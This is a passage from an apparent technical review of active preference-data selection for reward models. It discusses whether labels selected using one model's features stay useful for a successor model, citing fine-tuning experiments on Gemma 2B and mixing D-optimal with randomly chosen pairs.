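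Among the six studies, Lin and colleagues provide the closest evidence on preference data. They created two starting models by fine-tuning Gemma 2B on separate sets of examples, divided a preference dataset into three clusters by content, and trained both models on each cluster. One cluster gave the second model its best win rate and the first model its worst. So the best labels can depend on the model even when the architecture is the same. However, no active rule chose the clusters. The six resulting models also represent only one run per combination of starting model and cluster, so some of the difference may be noise.

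Shen and colleagues' experiment tests a mild form of transfer, because each retrained network learned from pairs selected using earlier networks' features. D-opt's lead shows that the pairs it selected remained useful after retraining. However, all the networks used the same frozen embeddings, and each new network's features could be used to select the next batch. A new backbone would change the embeddings, and a reward model built on it might have to be trained on the old labels alone.

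The bound for z′ = Az + w from the previous section also applies here, with z′ as the successor's feature difference. The main danger is a contrast that the successor represents but the old labels hardly cover. One could check for such contrasts before training by computing the successor's features for the labelled pairs and a sample of new ones, then looking for new pairs with a large z′ᵀM′⁻¹z′.

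Mixing in random pairs gives some protection here too. Suppose a team chooses 80% of its pairs by D-optimal design and 20% at random. The designed pairs alone supply 80% of the information in a fully designed set of the same size, so the mixed set is at least 80% as efficient. For the successor, the random pairs guarantee about 20% efficiency relative to a fully random set, however badly the designed pairs suit the new features. A larger random share would raise the second guarantee and lower the first.
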